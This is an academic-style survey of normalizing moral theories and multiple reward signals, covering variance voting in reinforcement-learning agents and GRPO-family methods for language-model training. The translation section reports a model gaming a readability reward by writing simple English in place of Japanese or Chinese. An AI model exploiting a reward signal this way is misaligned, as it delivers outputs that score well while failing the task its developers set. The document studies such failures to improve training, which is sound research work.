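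The scheme fails when there are only two people. Whoever has even slightly more influence points gets her ideal outcome, because the other person can never cancel her votes. If they have equal points, every efficient outcome is an equilibrium, and the result depends on how the organizer searches for one.

Coordination is a problem in groups of any size. Suppose one person values parks three times as much as libraries, another has the opposite preference, and each has 100 points. Acting separately, they cast a total of 12.6 votes for each good. If they agree to split their points evenly, 50 on each good, they cast a total of 14.1 votes for each, and both get more of what they want. Two ministries that consult each other before submitting their scores could do the same.

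Hylland and Zeckhauser accept these limits. They report, without giving the proof, that when there are two or more goods, an efficient procedure can make honesty best whatever others do only if it makes one person a dictator. They expect lying to be unwise in large groups, where few people know enough about the others to benefit from it, but they regard this as an empirical question. Their expectation applies less well to ministries or advocates of moral theories, who are usually few and often know what their opponents think.

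### Planting an option

Adding a dominated option can reverse a decision even if everyone reports honestly, as option R did in the comparison of range and variance. This can therefore affect a person deliberating alone, since someone else may have written the list she is choosing from. The reply that theories aren't agents, and so can't misreport their values, doesn't protect her from this.

Suppose she has 60% credence in T1 and 40% in T2, and an adviser who prefers B adds option D to her list.

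| Option | T1 (60%) | T2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| D | −10 | 0 |

Before D was added, the only options were A and B, and A won because T1 has more credence. D is worse than B on both theories, but adding it increases T1's range from 1 to 11 and leaves T2's unchanged. The next table compares A's advantage over B on T1 with B's advantage over A on T2, after scaling and weighting by credence.

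| Method | Options | A's advantage on T1 | B's advantage on T2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| Narrow range | A, B, D | 0.05 | 0.40 | B |
| Narrow variance | A, B | 1.20 | 0.80 | A |
| Narrow variance | A, B, D | 0.12 | 0.85 | B |

With D on the list, A wins under range only if her credence in T1 is above about 92%, and under variance only if it is above about 91%. Adding D also switches the winner from A to B under the other four statistics. D could be much less bad and still switch the winner, since any value below −0.5 on T1 is enough under range and any value below about −0.72 is enough under variance.

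Ignoring dominated options, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* does, would remove D. The adviser can get around this by raising D's value on T2 from 0 to 1.01, very slightly above B's. No option then dominates D. D still loses by a wide margin because its value on T1 is so low, and B still wins under both range and variance.

A supporter of A can respond by adding an option worth 0 on T1 and −10 on T2. The two theories then have equal spreads again, and A wins. The supporter of B could answer with an option worth −100 on T1, and so on. The advantage would go to whoever can think of the option with the lowest value on the opposing theory. Counting only available options gives limited protection, since most people could do something terrible at any moment. The adviser may only be mentioning an option that was already available.

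Planted options also give people a reason to lie. If a supporter of T1 supplies its values and scores D honestly, D takes up nearly all of her theory's variance, even though she knows it will never win. If she instead claims that D is halfway between A and B, A's weighted advantage on T1 under narrow variance rises from 0.12 to 1.47, and A wins. We can't rely on honest scores under a rule that lets a theory's supporters gain by understating how bad an atrocity such as D is.

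### Who sets the weights

A fixed measure over all possible options blocks the trick, because D then has the same weight whether or not it is on the list. Suppose that A, B and D are the only possible options, that D has weight $w$, and that A and B share the rest equally. The variances are

$$\sigma_1^2=0.25+110w-110.25w^2,\qquad \sigma_2^2=\frac{1-w^2}{4}.$$

A wins as long as $\sigma_1$ is less than 1.5 times $\sigma_2$, where 1.5 is the ratio of her credences. This requires D's weight $w$ to be below about 0.28%. Whether or not D is on the list, A wins if $w$ is 0.2% and B wins if it is 0.4%.

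The adviser can no longer change the result by adding D, but whoever sets D's weight can, and a difference of a fifth of a percentage point is enough. A low weight keeps T1's variance small and its influence large, so supporters of T1 will claim that options like D hardly ever arise, while supporters of T2 will claim that they are common.

The 2020 paper's proposal to use fundamental priors helps a person deliberating alone, because the adviser can't change her priors by telling her about D. He might still influence what she thinks they are. A government has no single set of priors, and if it asks its ministries for theirs, they can misreport those too. The square-root scheme has a similar weakness, because its outcome can depend on the units the group uses to measure each good, and someone has to choose those units.

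A fixed list of typical decisions is easier to inspect than a set of priors, but people can plant entries in it while someone is compiling it. Suppose the list has a thousand two-option decisions, each with a gap of 1 on both T1 and T2, and the agent averages the variance over them. Adding one decision with a gap of 36 on T1 and none on T2 makes T1's standard deviation more than 1.5 times T2's, which is enough to reverse the choice between A and B at 60% credence in T1. One entry can have this much effect because variance squares the gaps, which rewards honest scores but also gives extreme entries more weight. If she averages the mean difference or the median deviation instead, the planted decision needs a gap of more than 500 to have the same effect.

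Closing the list before anyone knows which decision is coming wouldn't solve this, because a planted entry weakens T1 in every later decision. Drawing the entries at random from a record of past decisions would make planting harder, as long as nobody with a stake in the result controlled the record.

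## Learning agents that act on several moral theories

A programmer who wants a machine to weigh several moral theories has to write each theory down as numbers, which requires choosing the units. A common approach is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. A rule that assigns an action to each state is called a policy, and over many attempts the agent learns one that collects as much total reward as possible.

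Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, brought variance normalization into this setting. They replace the single reward with a choice-worthiness function $W_i$ for each theory. The simplest way to combine these is to weight them by the credences $C_i$ and train an ordinary agent on the sum:

$$R(s,a,s')=\sum_i C_i\,W_i(s,a,s').$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. This is MEC applied at every step, and it has the same problem of units because the training algorithm receives only the total.

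Ecoffet and Lehman test their methods in grid worlds, small boards on which the agent moves one tile at a time. The scenarios adapt the earlier trolley case, with $X$ people on the main track and a switch that the agent must reach in time. Some versions add the large man, or a "doomsday" tile that harms a great many people. The table shows the values they wrote for two theories.

| Scenario | Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
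|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch, hitting 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing, hitting X people | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Switch, hitting 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing, hitting X people | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Switch, hitting 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing, hitting X people | −X | 0 |
| | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

In the classic scenario with five people on the track, an agent trained on the weighted sum should switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. Multiplying the deontological values by ten raises the threshold to 71%, even though the theory is the same. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions and found that the decisions changed in this way under the weighted sum but not under variance voting.

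### The variance of what, and over which states

A move's immediate value on each theory isn't enough to vote on it, because walking toward a switch harms nobody in itself. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore train a neural network for each theory to estimate $Q_i(s,a)$, the total choice-worthiness on theory $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual policy. That policy is the compromise between the theories, not the best policy on theory $i$ alone.

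1. In each state, compute the variance of $Q_i$ over the $k$ available actions, where $\mu_i(s)$ is their mean.
2. Average this variance over the states the agent encounters under its policy:
$$\sigma_i^2=\mathbf{E}_s\left[\frac1k\sum_a\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\bigr)^2\right].$$
3. In the present state, take the action with the highest value of
$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

The program also adds a tiny constant to $\sigma_i^2$, so that it never divides by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions.

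This is the version of broad normalization that averages variances within decisions, except that the weights come from the agent's behavior instead of its priors. Once the standard deviations settle, the agent is equivalent to one trained on a single reward in which theory $i$ has the weight $C_i/\sigma_i$. Its exchange rates are then constant, which keeps it from choosing plans that are worse on every theory. But changing the credences later also changes the rates, because the agent will behave differently and encounter different states. Ecoffet and Lehman train another network to predict each theory's variance from the credences, so a designer can change the credences without retraining the agent.

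The guard scenario shows why $Q_i$ has to be estimated under the compromise policy. The agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. The lie doesn't matter on utilitarianism, while on deontology it is wrong but much less wrong than pushing. Q-learning, a common training method, estimates each theory's values as if the best action on that theory will always come next. The utilitarian vote for lying is then too strong, because it is calculated as if the push will follow. The agent often lies and then doesn't push, which is no better than doing nothing on utilitarianism and worse on deontology. Estimating the values from the action the agent actually takes next almost eliminates this mistake.

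### Voting with a budget

The rival scheme, Nash voting, gives each theory the same budget for an episode (one run through the scenario). Each theory has its own network, which casts votes for or against actions and learns to maximize choice-worthiness according to that theory. Each vote uses up budget equal to its absolute size, and the agent multiplies it by its credence in the theory before adding up the votes.

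In the classic scenario, Nash voting followed whichever theory had more credence, however many people were on the track, because there was only one decision and each network spent its whole budget on its preferred action. When an episode contained two trolley problems, with the second $X$ unknown during the first, the networks saved some of their budget if the first decision had low stakes, so stakes made some difference.

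Variance voting responded to the stakes even with one decision per episode. This may seem surprising, since a narrow method that compares two options only counts credence. The reason is that $X$ varied between 1 and 10 during training. If we treat each episode as a single choice, the typical gap between the options on utilitarianism is about 5.2 (the root mean square of $X-1$), while on deontology it is always 1. With credence $c$ in utilitarianism, the agent switches when

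$$c\,\frac{X-1}{5.2}>1-c.$$

With ten people on the track, this requires a credence of about 37%, and with two, about 84%. If every episode had the same $X$, the agent would again follow the theory in which it has more credence.

Switching is a compromise in the double scenario, since it is nearly as good as pushing on utilitarianism and much better on deontology. Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never chose it, and instead pushed or did nothing, depending on which theory had more credence. Variance voting chose to switch when the credences were similar, and over a wider range of credences as $X$ grew. Nash voting sometimes compromised too when the networks were trained without information about their opponent's values, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason it otherwise failed to compromise.

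Nash voting and variance voting are closely related. Suppose each vote uses up budget equal to its square instead of its absolute size, and each theory's votes must be proportional to its true value differences. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that, if the sequence of states is fixed, the votes that use up the whole budget are exactly those of variance voting. In practice, the squared rule made Nash voting less stable when the networks could choose their votes freely.

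### Where variance voting failed

Triggering doomsday is wrong under both theories and the agent never does it, but adding the option to the board made variance voting do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. In the single-choice version of the calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed for variance voting to save ten people rises from about 37% to about 78%. Doomsday's value of −300 weakens utilitarianism's vote in the same way as the planted options in the previous section. Nash voting was unaffected, since its networks gained nothing by spending their budgets on an option that wasn't going to win.

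Ecoffet and Lehman considered deleting dominated options, but they argue that a third theory that favors doomsday would bring that option back, even with very little credence. They also suggest computing the variance only over actions the policy takes, but leave this for later work.

Variance voting can also fail to settle on a policy. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, an agent with equal credence in two theories first goes left or right, and each choice leads to a further decision. Going right is better by 100 on theory 1, and going left is better by 100 on theory 2. If the agent goes left, the next decision matters more on theory 2, so the average variances are 1,252 on theory 1 and 1,300 on theory 2. The lower variance gives theory 1 slightly more influence, and the agent changes to going right. The decision on that side is a mirror image, so theory 2 then has more influence and the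 agent changes back. An agent that went each way half the time would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that might learn to do this, but they did not test it.

### What a toy world can show

These experiments are good at exposing faults, since one scenario is enough to show that a scheme ignores compromises or that an unused option changes its choices. They also raise the question of how to normalize when a moral choice consists of many small moves, which philosophers had mostly not addressed.

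These results give much less evidence about how often the faults would matter. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once and present their plots as qualitative. Where training was unstable, they picked the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium. They leave more realistic environments, and reward functions that recognize morally relevant events, to future work.

The choice of training episodes also acts as a measure over options. If $X$ ranged from 1 to 100 during training instead of from 1 to 10, the agent in the single-choice calculation would need a credence of about 86% in utilitarianism to save ten people, up from 37%. A designer could therefore reduce utilitarianism's influence on the agent by adding episodes with more people on the track.

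The theories are also much simplified. In the double scenario, under deontology, pushing the man is exactly four times as bad as switching, and normalization preserves that ratio whether or not any deontologist accepts it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object more generally that an ordinary moral reward gives only one respect in which an action can be good or bad, whereas people usually think that promises and harms are reasons of different kinds, which can't always be added up. The only justification such an agent can give for its action is also that it maximized the reward.

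### Scores from language models

Later systems get the values from models trained on text instead of having people write them by hand. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three copies of a language model, one each on examples labeled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The utilitarian model outputs a score, and the deontological model outputs the probability that an act is permissible. The virtue ethics model selects the character trait that best fits the act, and a word list supplies how positive that trait is. Because these outputs have no common unit, they divide each model's scores by their standard deviation over the available options, then add the results with equal credence in each theory. They used only the available options because a representative set of actions was hard to select.

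On a test of commonsense moral judgments, the combination was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. This isn't evidence for equal variance in particular, because a simple majority vote among three judges with those accuracies would be right about 84% of the time if their errors were independent. In a second test, three doctoral students in philosophy compared pairs of actions. Equal variance matched their judgments on 14 of 16 pairs, against 13 for Delphi, a model trained on commonsense judgments. With two options and equal credences, equal variance gives the same answer as a majority vote, barring ties.

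The training examples also matched the theories only loosely. For utilitarianism, people had rated only the well-being of the person in each sentence, not that of everyone affected.

Several systems from 2025 put moral theories on a common scale by using percentages. For example, *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* prompts a language model to rate how moral and how immoral an act is under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense, with each pair of ratings adding up to 100. This gives every theory the same scale, but the ratings estimate how likely the public is to see the act as moral, not how choice-worthy it is, so a petty theft and a murder could both come out as 95% immoral.

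Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, use similar figures to train a reinforcement-learning agent. A language model takes five ethical positions in turn (consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice) and, for each, divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions. A formula originally used to combine sensor readings turns the five sets of beliefs into one reward. A separate penalty keeps the agent close to the policy it had already learned for its main task, so someone still has to decide how much weight that task gets relative to the moral reward.

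Beliefs that add up to 1 can't show that more is at stake in one decision than in another. They also bring back the problem of duplicate options. If the model puts 0.6 on going around an obstacle and there are two equally good ways around it, each may get 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 on a worse action.

The formula gives less weight to beliefs that conflict with the rest, which makes sense for a faulty sensor. But a moral theory that disagrees with four others isn't necessarily faulty, and the reduction doesn't depend on anyone's credence in it. The formula also treats agreement as independent evidence, so five theories that each favor an action by 60% to 40% produce a combined belief of about 88%.

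Dubey and colleagues tested the agent in two toy worlds. In one, a robot fetches milk from a room of babies and should soothe the crying ones without waking the others. A hand-written reward of 1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one worked best. In the other, a car should rescue grandmothers without hitting other cars or changing lanes too often. A hand-written reward of 400 per rescue and 20 for staying in lane led to many rescues but also to excessive collisions and lane changes. The agent trained on the language model's combined beliefs balanced these goals better. Dubey and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether people would agree with its trade-off.

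### Systems without a common scale

Other designers avoid the problem of units. *MoralReason* (2025) trains a language model to follow one moral framework at a time, so the model never has to compare two. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories by priority. A higher-ranked theory prevails over a lower one no matter how much is at stake according to the lower one, and a separate procedure based on arguments handles theories of equal rank. *MET* (2026) has a language model choose a method from a list that includes following the most credible theory and maximizing expected value. The prompt describes expected value without specifying a unit.

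Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, keep expected choice-worthiness but let the credence in each theory differ between actions. They set aside how theories get their values. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either a patient or a stock of insulin. The robot can't predict well how many people the insulin would save, so it gives utilitarianism less credence when evaluating that option. Szabo and Modgil show that the robot may then reject an option that every theory prefers, and argue that this can be reasonable.

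Suppose saving the insulin is worth 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on deontology, and saving the patient is worth 9 and 1. The robot has equal credence in the theories when it evaluates saving the patient, but only 1/11 in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin. Saving the patient then scores 5 and saving the insulin 2.7, although both theories favor saving the insulin. If we subtract 10 from both utilitarian values, saving the insulin scores 1.8 and saving the patient 0. Under ordinary MEC, this subtraction would not change the ranking. When credences vary between actions, the ranking can depend on each theory's zero point as well as its unit, and dividing by the standard deviation does not set the zero point.

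## Scaling several reward signals in language-model training

Developers usually train language models on several scores at once. A developer might score an answer for correctness, format and length, and also use a reward model, a learned function that rates outputs. The training algorithm needs one number per output, so the developer has to combine scores in unrelated units. Most parts of this problem have a counterpart in the problem of putting moral theories on a common scale.

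| Moral uncertainty | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| Theory | Reward signal (a reward model or an automatic check) |
| Credence | Weight |
| Decision | Prompt |
| Options | Outputs that the model produces for the prompt |
| Expected choice-worthiness | Weighted sum of the signals |

The analogy with moral uncertainty is weakest for the weights, because a weight usually expresses a priority and not a belief, as a credence does. A developer who gives brevity a weight of 0.3 doesn't think there is a 30% chance that brevity is the true goal. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) say in *MO-GRPO* that weights could encode "preferences or confidence", since some goals matter more than others and some reward models are more reliable than others. A single number doesn't show which of the two the developer meant, although testing the reward model should change only her confidence. Since weights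 aren't credences, the principle of equal say gives her no reason to equalize the signals. She may still want to equalize them so that a weight of 0.3 has a definite meaning.

Another difference is that training makes outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, by an amount that depends on the score, rather than picking the output with the highest sum. Multiplying all the values in one decision by ten changes nothing under MEC, but in training it gives that prompt more weight relative to the others, because every prompt changes the same network.

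### What a reward model's unit measures

Many reward models come from pairwise choices. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer fits scores $r$ so that

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the probability that an annotator picks A. The scores are therefore in units of log-odds. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer an answer without spelling mistakes to the same answer with several. The gap is then 2.9. Suppose only 60% prefer an answer that gives a safe dose of a medicine, because many don't notice that the dose in the other answer is dangerous. That gap is 0.41, about a seventh as large.

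The unit measures how consistently annotators agree, not how important the matter is. Two reward models fitted to the same group's choices, one for style and one for safety, would share this unit. Even so, adding their scores without normalizing them would treat the spelling mistakes as seven times as important as the dangerous dose.

Annotators never compare answers to different prompts, so their pairwise choices also do not determine what constant to add to each prompt's scores. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes this arbitrary constant.

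### The signal with the largest spread

Suppose a developer adds two uncorrelated signals with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. Their variances are 0.01 and 4, so the first signal contributes 0.25% of the variance of the sum, and its correlation with the sum is 0.05. The model will learn almost entirely from the second signal, even if the developer didn't intend that.

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, does not correct this. For each prompt, the model produces a group of outputs, often between 4 and 16. If output $j$ gets $r_{k,j}$ on signal $k$, which has weight $w_k$, its score is

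$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},\qquad R_j=\sum_k w_k\,r_{k,j},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group.

This is a narrow normalization, but it scales the total reward, so the two signals still contribute 0.25% and 99.75%. GRPO equalizes prompts rather than signals, giving each prompt the same spread of scores however much its outputs differ in quality. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that narrow methods make every decision equally important. Their objection is stronger here because each prompt's influence on the shared network comes at the expense of the others'.

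Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward signal for accuracy and another for readability. The readability signal varied more. Under GRPO, a version of Llama raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing simple English. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training.

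Their remedy, MO-GRPO, divides each signal by its standard deviation within the group before adding them up. The share of outputs in the wrong language fell to 5.6%. A language model acting as judge preferred MO-GRPO's Japanese translations to those of the untrained model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

Fixing the readability signal directly worked almost as well. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for outputs that were not in Chinese, the share of such outputs fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. The judge preferred GRPO's outputs to those of the untrained model 71.5% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 74.0% of the time. Scaling therefore made little difference once the signal was better designed, although it had limited the damage from the original signal.

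Another test combined a reward model that tends to give long answers higher scores with a signal that rewards staying near a reference length. With the Qwen model, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result when both signals matter. But it also means training achieved very little, which can happen whenever two opposed signals have equal influence.

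### Scaling the sum or each signal

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the same method for a different reason. Its example has two outputs and two pass/fail checks, each worth 1 point. The first output fails both checks, and the second passes one or both.

| Checks the second output passes | Totals | Scaling the sum | Scaling each signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
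| Both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Once the sum is scaled, passing both checks earns no more reward than passing one. The division keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also points out, and it does the same to moral theories in a two-option decision. Scaling each signal separately preserves the difference between passing one check and passing both. GDPO then rescales all the sums in a training batch together, so that adding more signals doesn't make the updates larger.

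The example shows that GRPO loses information, but it's a weaker argument for scaling each signal, because subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also separates the cases, giving scores of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu, Dong and colleagues reply that GDPO can produce many more distinct patterns of scores when there are more outputs or more signals. Having more patterns isn't an advantage in itself, since adding random numbers would also produce them.

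One of their other examples fails. Three outputs each have a total of 1, because the first two pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. GRPO gives all three a score of 0, and Liu, Dong and colleagues say that GDPO would not. But GDPO gives the outputs 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first check, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second. With equal weights these scores cancel, so GDPO also gives every output 0.

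The experiments are better evidence. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with a format signal of 0 or 1 and a correctness signal from −3 to 3. Over five runs with each method, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, while GRPO averaged 30.2% and 76.3%. For a model twice the size, GDPO's gains over GRPO were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting.

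They also trained a mathematics model to answer correctly and to keep its answers under 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Before this training, the model answered 29.8% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, correctly, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit. Training with GRPO reduced the share of overlong answers to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%. GDPO reduced the share to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%.

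Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference in *CorrGRPO*, where they trained coding models of four sizes on seven signals. GDPO's average pass rate on four tests was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Each signal was a score between 0 and 1 and already had a hand-set weight, so there may have been little mismatch for GDPO to correct.

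CorrGRPO, their own method, beat both at every size, by 0.8 to 2.6 points over the better of the two, but it doesn't equalize the signals. It keeps the raw weighted sum and changes only the divisor, which it computes from the correlations between the signals instead of their covariances. In their worked example, one of three signals supplies 91.1% of the variance of the sum. GRPO divides by about 3.9 and CorrGRPO by about 2.3, so every output's score grows by about 70%, but the order of the outputs and each signal's share stay the same. If the gains are real, they come from changing how much each prompt counts rather than from balancing the signals better.

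### Weights that do not set priorities

Even with a common scale, a weight may not have the effect the developer expects. Liu, Dong and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently raise it. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. Length is much easier to improve than correctness, so the model improved length first at almost any weight.

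Under MEC, a morally uncertain agent compares options that are already available, so how hard it would be to find better ones doesn't affect the comparison. But training changes which outputs the model produces, so the result depends on how easy each reward is to increase as well as on the weights given to the rewards.

Liu, Dong and colleagues had more success when they gave the length point only to correct answers. With GDPO, a larger model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on length then had a steadier effect. This reward rule resembles ranking theories by priority more than weighing them, because an incorrect answer gains nothing by being short.

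### Whether to divide at all

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that GRPO shouldn't divide by the standard deviation. When nearly all the outputs for a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the scores and gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. They call this question-level difficulty bias, and their method, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean.

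For a pass/fail check and a large group, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement at pass rate $p$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, and it grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%. Dr. GRPO gives every improvement the same weight.

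In practice, groups are small and the bias is milder. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports measurements with eight outputs per prompt. When the outputs' scores differed, the scaling factor averaged 2.84 on a set of hard prompts, 17% higher than the 2.43 on easy ones. Groups in which every output got the same score caused a larger imbalance, because they contribute nothing to training. On average, the hard prompts contributed to 2.1 steps per training run and the easy prompts to 5.3.

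Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on mathematics questions with correctness as the only reward signal. It kept answers from growing steadily longer and made incorrect ones much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by answer length, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The second change probably did more to shorten the answers.

Later tests of dropping only the standard deviation gave conflicting results. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping it raised the main measure by 0.06 on average. In the tool-calling experiment with two signals, however, the model trained without it produced the correct format 0% of the time, compared with 76.3% under GRPO.

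A likely explanation is that dividing by the standard deviation had accidentally kept the format signal influential. Correctness could vary by 6 points and format by only 1. When a prompt's outputs differed only in format, the standard deviation was small, so GRPO enlarged those differences until the prompt counted as much as any other. Without the division, the prompts on which correctness varied had much more influence. Liu, Chen and colleagues' criticism may be right for one signal but poor advice for a developer who adds several raw signals together.

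Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards may also help when there is only one signal. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division gives each prompt its own step size, suited to how sharply the objective curves for that prompt. On this account, the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts helps training instead of distorting it.

### One failure in eight

When each signal is scaled separately, the same problem arises across signals instead of across prompts. Suppose seven of eight outputs pass a format check and one fails. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the failing output gets −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. In a group of $G$ outputs, a single failing output gets $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −3.9 for a group of 16. Some programs use the $n-1$ version of the standard deviation, which gives the failing output in the group of eight −2.47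 instead.

Now suppose that four of the eight outputs are correct, including the one with the bad format. After normalization, correct outputs get 1 for correctness and incorrect ones get −1. With equal weights, the correct output in the wrong format totals −1.65, while an incorrect output in the right format totals −0.62. On the raw points the two would tie. The incorrect output now scores higher because the gap between passing and failing is 3.02 for format and only 2 for correctness, as with the moral theories that have one bad option and two equal levels, respectively.

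A developer may want this effect if the rare failure is an answer that explains how to make a poison, but probably not if it's a missing bracket, even though the standard deviation is the same in both cases.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the influence of signals whose average score is close to the maximum. They multiply each signal's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average score rescaled so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reduction. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the averages in the example are typical of the whole batch, the weight on format is multiplied by 1/8 and the weight on correctness by 1/2. The correct output in the wrong format then scores 0.17, and the incorrect output scores −0.45.

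The method beat GDPO on the harder correctness goal in 12 of 15 comparisons, though with only one training run per setting. But the method would be risky for a safety check that 99% of outputs pass. Compared with a signal that half the outputs pass, a failure on that check gets 5 times as much weight under GDPO in a large group, and a tenth as much under this method with $\gamma=1$. Developers might choose either method for the same training run, and the weights would differ by a factor of 50.

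In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent one output from receiving most of the update for its prompt, which can happen when a signal is skewed or has only two values. They replace standard scores with values based on an output's rank and on the gaps to its neighbors, after compressing large gaps with a logarithm. The company Meituan used the method to train its LongCat-Flash model. Bai and colleagues report that writing and instruction following improved, while reasoning and coding were about as good as with other methods.

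### Noise at full size

Dividing a signal by its standard deviation rescales real differences and noise alike. Suppose the true differences on a signal have a standard deviation of 0.01 and its random errors have one of 0.1. After scaling, the signal has as much variance as any other, but 99% of it is noise. If the developer adds it with equal weight to a reliable signal, noise makes up about half the variance of the sum. If the developer instead adds the raw values, and the reliable signal has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up only 1%.

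Normalization similarly gives more influence to a moral theory that has become closer to indifferent between options, but the differences in value that remain are still part of the theory. When all outputs are equally good by the standard a reward signal measures, any remaining differences in reward may be only measurement error.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives some evidence that this matters. Dropping the division by the standard deviation improved both quality and diversity when the signal came from a reward model based on pairwise choices, but had little effect when the signal was noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. With the same underlying noise, a standard deviation ten times smaller raises the bound a hundredfold.

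*DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to signals that vary a lot within a group and less to those that vary little, which is the opposite of equalizing them. It does this on the assumption that small variation is mostly noise. That assumption would be wrong for an accurate signal that happens to have a small unit, such as the translation-accuracy score that GRPO neglected.

### Counting the same thing twice

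Equal variance gives signals equal influence only if they are uncorrelated. For $K$ signals scaled to equal variance, Ichihara and colleagues derive the correlation between signal $i$ and the sum:

$$\frac{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_{ij}}{\sqrt{K+\sum_j\sum_{l\neq j}\rho_{jl}}},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between signals $i$ and $j$. Suppose there are three signals, two of them correlated at 0.9 and the third independent of both. The first two correlate with the sum at $1.9/\sqrt{4.8}=0.87$ each and the third at $1/\sqrt{4.8}=0.46$.

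Correlated moral theories form blocs in the same way, but someone who splits a theory in two has to divide her credence between the versions. A developer who adds a second check for nearly the same thing usually gives it its own weight, which increases the total weight on that goal without the developer deciding to.

Whether this needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) distinguish three readings in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. The table applies each reading to the three signals, with intended weights of 1.

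| What the weights are supposed to fix | Weights applied | Correlation with the sum, first two | Correlation with the sum, third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a point on each signal | 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| The weights of uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one signal | 0.73, 0.73, 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Each signal's covariance with the sum | 0.53, 0.53, 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

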